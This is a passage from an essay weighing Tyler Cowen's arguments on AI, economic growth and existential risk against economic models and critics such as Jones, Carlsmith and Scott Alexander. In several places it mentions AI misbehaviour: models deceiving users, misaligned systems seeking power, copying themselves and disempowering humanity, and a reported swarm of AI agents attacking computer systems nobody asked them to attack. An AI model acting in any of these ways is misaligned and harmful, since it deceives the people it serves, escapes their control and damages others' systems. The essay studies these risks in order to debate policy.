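where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, and k is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly risk responds to technology and to consumption, and β is the larger. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves a hundredfold. If people consume everything they can, the risk is 100 times as high. If they consume a tenth of what they could, the risk stays where it was and they are still ten times richer. At a twentieth, they are five times richer and the risk is a quarter of what it was.

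Poor societies won't make that sacrifice because they badly need the goods, but rich ones may, since further goods add little to their lives and they have more to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safe period start sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that even a government that heavily discounts future well-being will eventually spend a lot on safety. A discount rate of zero gives it reason to spend more and to start earlier.

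Cowen likes this work. He commented on a draft, and when the latest version came out, he posted its abstract on Marginal Revolution and called it "self-recommending" (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

However, AI may not fit the assumptions. The favourable result concerns technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speeding up a dangerous technology while protective measures improve at their old pace can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. AI companies would be doing something similar if they made models more capable faster than researchers learned to control them. Speed can also be dangerous in itself if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. 2PM's *On "Existential Risk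 and Growth"* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that covers this case. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, finishing in half the time still doubles the total risk.

Another difficulty is who sets safety policy in the model. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that an earlier version of the model treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling as people get richer. This objection is especially awkward for Cowen, who wants the United States to press ahead because he thinks countries cannot agree to restrain AI, since the Kuznets curve requires somebody to impose restraint. Each country could still buy safety for itself, but that would not protect it from a rival's mistake.

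### How much risk growth can justify

Jones takes the danger as given and asks how much of it we should accept. In the simpler of the two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using AI raises income by g percent and carries a risk of extinction of δ percent. It is worth continuing for another year as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v at about 6 for Americans today. If AI raised income by 10 percent a year, people should begin using it at a risk of 1 percent a year but not at 2 percent.

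When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones measures this with γ, the same quantity as η in the discounting formula. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar, and when γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. If the risk is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when income is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

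Cowen's forecast justifies far less risk. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, Jones's rule allows a yearly extinction risk of 0.5% divided by 6, or about 1 in 1,200. The discount rate doesn't affect this calculation, because the extra income and the loss from extinction would both last for ever. Cowen may well believe the risk is lower than that, but he cannot infer that from the value of growth.

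Jones's other model has a single gamble at the start, after which AI either kills everyone or delivers its benefits. It shows the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent |

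With γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life. These figures assume that the future counts for less with distance. When AI does not lengthen lives, the largest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the rate at which the future counts for less for any reason. As r approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because the gamble puts an endless future at stake in return for a limited gain. Cowen's future is not endless. If a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe is the only reason to count it for less, r is 0.1 percent, and with γ equal to 2 the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

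Cowen could fairly object that a γ of 2 undervalues wealth, since it implies that infinite riches would make life only a sixth better than it is now. He guesses that technology might make life twice as good, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.17. The acceptable risk is then 43 percent with Jones's discounting and about 12 percent when r is 0.1 percent, so counting future people equally still makes the gamble much less attractive.

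The answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's model, when AI halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too and the population would be larger. In a simplified example where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for the longer lives. Cowen does expect AI to help people live much longer, so his premises support accepting AI's risks more strongly on this ground than on the ground of higher income. But he refused almost the same bet in his answer to Dourado about doubling or losing the galaxy. Jones also notes that in his model a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject.

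### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

Cowen said in 2023 that international cooperation was not available, but by late 2026 that was less clearly true. During the summer, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", as the newsletter *Faster, Please!* reported. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI models to improve more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he wants democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed and to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

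*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators. He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These events weaken Cowen's pessimism only slightly, because a hotline is far from an agreement to slow down.

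Yglesias (2026) mentions in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that, days before Amodei's first essay, Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Cowen's earlier arguments apply more directly to Amodei's plan. Like Cowen, Amodei thinks that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. But Amodei believes the United States could gain a year or two for safety work without losing its lead.

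On Cowen's own growth forecast, a delay that lost two full years of AI's contribution to growth would leave income only about 1 percent lower in every later year. By Jones's rule, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.17 percentage points. If AI added 2.5 points a year to growth, as in the middle of Moll and Imas's range, the threshold would be about 0.8 points.

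If medical progress from AI could halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, a two-year delay would lead to additional deaths equal to about 1 percent of the population. That is a grave loss, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Cowen counts their well-being equally with ours. On the premises of *Stubborn Attachments*, a short delay would therefore probably be justified if it made AI even modestly safer. To reject such a delay, Cowen would have to show that it would do little for safety, become much longer, or let China overtake the United States.

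## Why does Cowen doubt predictions of AI catastrophe, and how do critics reply?

Delaying AI for safety is worthwhile only if AI could cause a catastrophe, which Cowen thinks is unlikely. In his 2023 essay, he called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", supported work on alignment, and mentioned that he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. At St Andrews a few months earlier, he had ranked war, especially nuclear war, as a greater danger than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He disagrees with people who think catastrophe is highly probable, but he mostly criticizes their reasoning and says little about how AI systems work.

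### Radical agnosticism

Nobody who saw the first printing presses or coal-fired engines had much idea of what would follow, and Cowen thinks we can't foresee the effects of AI any better. People can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but not its effects over decades. He therefore refuses to argue with predictions of doom on their own terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, and sees no reason to single out extinction from the other remote possibilities.

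He also mocks nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, an internet forum where people have debated AI risk for many years. He has a point about long arguments. If each of nine steps has an 80 percent chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the whole argument has only a 13 percent chance. Someone who finds every step convincing may feel much surer of the conclusion than those odds justify.

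The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

Alexander tries to strengthen Cowen's argument by starting from how rarely inventions have threatened humanity, but he finds that the answer depends on what we compare AI with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped us out, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Cowen gives no argument for preferring the first comparison.

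Another possible argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1 percent chance. Alexander answers that the outcomes need not be equally likely, and that anyone could shrink the figure further by thinking up additional harmless ones. Even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, the total risk could still be high. If there were 200 possible futures with a chance of half a percent each, and 60 of them ended in extinction, the total risk would be 30 percent.

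Other critics say their fears don't depend on any specific scenario. They expect that if people build systems that are smarter and faster than humans, can copy themselves, and pursue goals, those systems will end up in control. Someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted, without foreseeing the car, that industrial countries would dominate the rest. This argument is a better answer to Cowen than the starship, because it gives a reason to expect harm. It also needs more support, because it assumes that people will fail to control such systems, and only evidence about AI can settle whether they will.

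Alexander puts the risk of extinction at 33 percent and wants to know Cowen's figure. Cowen's "distant" could mean 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that the typical AI researcher gave in a survey Alexander cites. The difference matters because in Jones's model, a 1 percent risk may be worth taking for gains that would not justify a 10 percent risk.

Agnosticism also creates problems for Cowen's own views. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says nobody can make. And in his reply to Lenman, he argued that even a slight idea about something important is enough to act on.

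Much of the evidence about AI doesn't require long-range forecasts. Engineers can test today whether a system deceives its users. Suppose a company finds that its new model does, and decides not to release it. Cowen could fairly call this ordinary engineering, and the result wouldn't prove that a later model would cause a catastrophe. But it would be information about that risk that no comparison with Gutenberg's printing press could provide.

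### Easier to destroy than to create

Cowen argues that thoughtful people become alarmed because it is easy to describe how everything might end and very hard to describe how a complex future society would work. The longer they argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become. At some point, he writes, one's "inner Hayekian" has to take over. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that societies coordinate themselves using knowledge that no single mind possesses. On that view, our failure to imagine how a world with AI would work is weak evidence that it wouldn't, since a scholar in 1450 could not have described the modern economy either.

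This is a reason to give less weight to the fact that many clever people have argued themselves into worry. Whether they are right still depends on the steps of their argument. People may also be biased toward dismissing the risk, because they dislike thinking about extinction or own shares in AI companies.

People also don't always grow more pessimistic as they argue. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts on existential risk debate such risks for months with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group changed the other's views much.

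Cowen's premise that it is easier to destroy than to create can also support the pessimists. If it is true of actions as well as descriptions, a powerful technology needs more care, because one failure can undo many successes. Some critics add that good things have survived so far because the most capable minds on Earth were human and wanted to preserve them. They doubt this would continue once AI was more capable than people.

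### The demand for models

On the podcast EconTalk in May 2023, Cowen said that people worried about climate change or Covid had produced models that others could inspect and test against data. He said he knew of no such model for human extinction caused by AI, and he invited the people predicting it to produce one.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already done part of what Cowen asked in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

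| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80 percent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40 percent |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65 percent |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40 percent |
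| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Showing each step meets part of Cowen's demand, because a sceptic can see exactly which one to dispute. But the inputs are judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling both of the 40 percent figures raises the result to about 21 percent.

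Jones, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, have since published more formal models, but these don't estimate how dangerous AI is. Jones takes the risk as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a relationship between technology and risk, but nobody has measured its exponents for AI. Cowen's complaint that nobody has tested a model of AI catastrophe against data therefore still has force. However, there can be no past data on human extinction, so researchers can test only the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems seek power or resist control.

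His demand for a formal model is also hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, even a mathematically good model of them should not persuade him. And he has not offered a model in which AI turns out well.

### Betting on doom

Cowen thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should bet on it. The British science writer Tom Chivers objected that betting against shares would be a terrible idea for him, because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously. He also worries about a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, but then his winnings would be useless.

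Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a share index stands at 100, an option to sell it at 60 costs little, because it pays nothing unless the index falls below 60. If the index fell to 30, the option would pay 30. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and treating the money as an insurance premium if nothing happens. He thinks most disasters would cause great alarm well before everyone died, giving the owner time to cash in. If markets are bad at pricing such risks, as some of his critics maintain, the options should be a bargain. Since few people worried about AI buy them, he suspects that deep down they don't expect it to be so bad.

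Whether the options are worth buying depends on their price and on how worried the buyer is. Suppose an option returns 50 times its cost in a crash, so the buyer breaks even if the yearly chance of a crash is 2 percent. Suppose also that the ordinary chance is 1.5 percent, and that the difference is what sellers charge for bearing the risk. Someone who sees a 10 percent risk of extinction by AI over 20 years, and expects half of such catastrophes to begin with a market crash, would add about 0.26 percentage points to the yearly chance. The total of 1.76 percent is too low for the options to be profitable on average, though a cautious person might still want the insurance. If the 20-year risk were 33 percent, the total would be 2.5 percent and the options would be profitable on average. On these figures, Cowen's challenge is strong against people who think catastrophe is likely and fairly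 near, but much weaker against those who think it merely possible.

It also assumes that share prices would fall before a catastrophe. Prices might keep rising while people lost control, if companies run by AI were very profitable. Or a catastrophe might come too quickly for anyone to collect on a bet against the market.

Yglesias replied to Cowen in September 2026 that people who worry about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which made money, and to take a job at Anthropic paid partly in stock, which would have made money too. Some recommend call options, which pay out if the stock market rises rapidly. He says they believe that AI will become transformative and that this brings some chance of extinction. The chance of extinction drives their views on policy, but their investments depend more on the belief that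 AI will be transformative. In his view, their real disagreement is with investors who think AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

Cowen had already dismissed such trades as easy bets, because shares usually earn a normal return even when their owner's theory is wrong. He is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence that AI will kill anyone. But his inference about what the worriers secretly believe is weak. In 2018 he put the chance of a nuclear exchange within 30 years at about 5 percent, and if he owned no put options, that would not show that he expected a nuclear war to turn out fine.

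### What interest rates can show

Interest rates offer a test that does not depend on what the worriers do with their own savings. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the expected growth of consumption. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. ρ is the rate at which savers discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. This is the earlier discounting formula in different letters, but it describes how people actually save, whereas Cowen's rate of zero concerns how a society should value later generations.

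People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, which raises g, or to kill them, which raises ρ. In both cases, lenders demand a higher interest rate. When γ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise the real rate by 8 percentage points. A 33 percent risk of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, would raise it by about 1.3 points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. They also concluded that real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either an AI boom or extinction in the coming decades. That conclusion counts against forecasts of explosive growth as well as forecasts of doom, which is consistent with Cowen's view, since he expects neither.

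Later evidence points the same way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or came to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or near-limitless wealth as less likely. Their data end well before the advances of 2026, so the study doesn't cover how investors reacted to those.

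Even up-to-date interest rates could not show whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. Cowen's extra half point of growth would raise the real rate by half a point when γ is 1, and so would a 14 percent risk of extinction spread over 30 years. Government borrowing and ageing populations also affect rates. A frightening but survivable future might even lower them, because anxious people save more. Traders have little reason to correct a price that understates the risk of extinction, since they profit only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors do not expect a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that they have thought about it carefully.

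### Can alignment work backfire?

At St Andrews in 2022, Cowen said he suspected that people obsessed with alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it might do. He did not explain how thinking about these scenarios would bring them about. He also doubted that alignment could succeed, because even if researchers aligned 97 percent of systems, which he would consider phenomenal, the other 3 percent could copy themselves and take over.

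Taken literally, this is a very pessimistic argument. If each powerful system independently has a 97 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is about half with 23 systems and about 5 percent with 100. Many people who call for a slowdown would accept that reasoning.

Cowen has two ways to remain an optimist. He could doubt that AI will become "powerful enough to destroy everything", the only kind of AI his argument covers, though his agnosticism gives him no grounds for confidence that it won't. Or he could expect the aligned systems to contain the others, as police contain criminals. In that case, raising the share of aligned systems from 90 to 97 percent would be extremely valuable, and alignment work would deserve much more support than he gave it in the talk.

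By his 2023 essay, he was recommending "constructive work" on alignment, like the work people do to improve any other technology. The two statements are compatible if he objects to spreading stories of doom but approves of engineering that makes systems more reliable. In practice the two activities are hard to separate, because engineers usually have to imagine how a system could fail before they can test for it.

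### Cowen's position in 2026

Cowen's advice on policy has barely changed since 2022. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", he warned that America's enemies will not slow down even if its own government does. In August he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly. He acknowledged that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but said the technology would keep developing, much as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash.

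He is equally sceptical of predictions that AI will wreck the economy. Early in 2026, Citrini Research imagined a crisis in 2028 in which AI pushed unemployment above 10 percent and consumption collapsed. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported Cowen's view that little of the scenario rested on sound macroeconomics. In his New York speech in May, he predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), he expects lawyers, consultants and financiers to be more at risk than truck drivers, and regards the psychological and social strain of adjusting as a serious problem. He had already warned in 2023 that the disruption would be large, even if the benefits were larger.

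Cowen now sounds more confident that AI will not cause extinction than he did in 2023, when he held that nobody could know how AI would turn out. He ends his August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution by suggesting that AI will have some significant downsides but "really won't be that bad after all", and he calls these "words to live by". This is a forecast, which his radical agnosticism does not obviously allow. He did not support it with new evidence about the safety of AI systems.

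Cowen also doesn't base his confidence on a belief that AI has stopped improving. In a February 2026 Free Press column headed "An AI Breakthrough That Will Go Down in History", he told readers to watch what would happen as AI systems started writing their own code. Seven months later, Amodei gave AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down.
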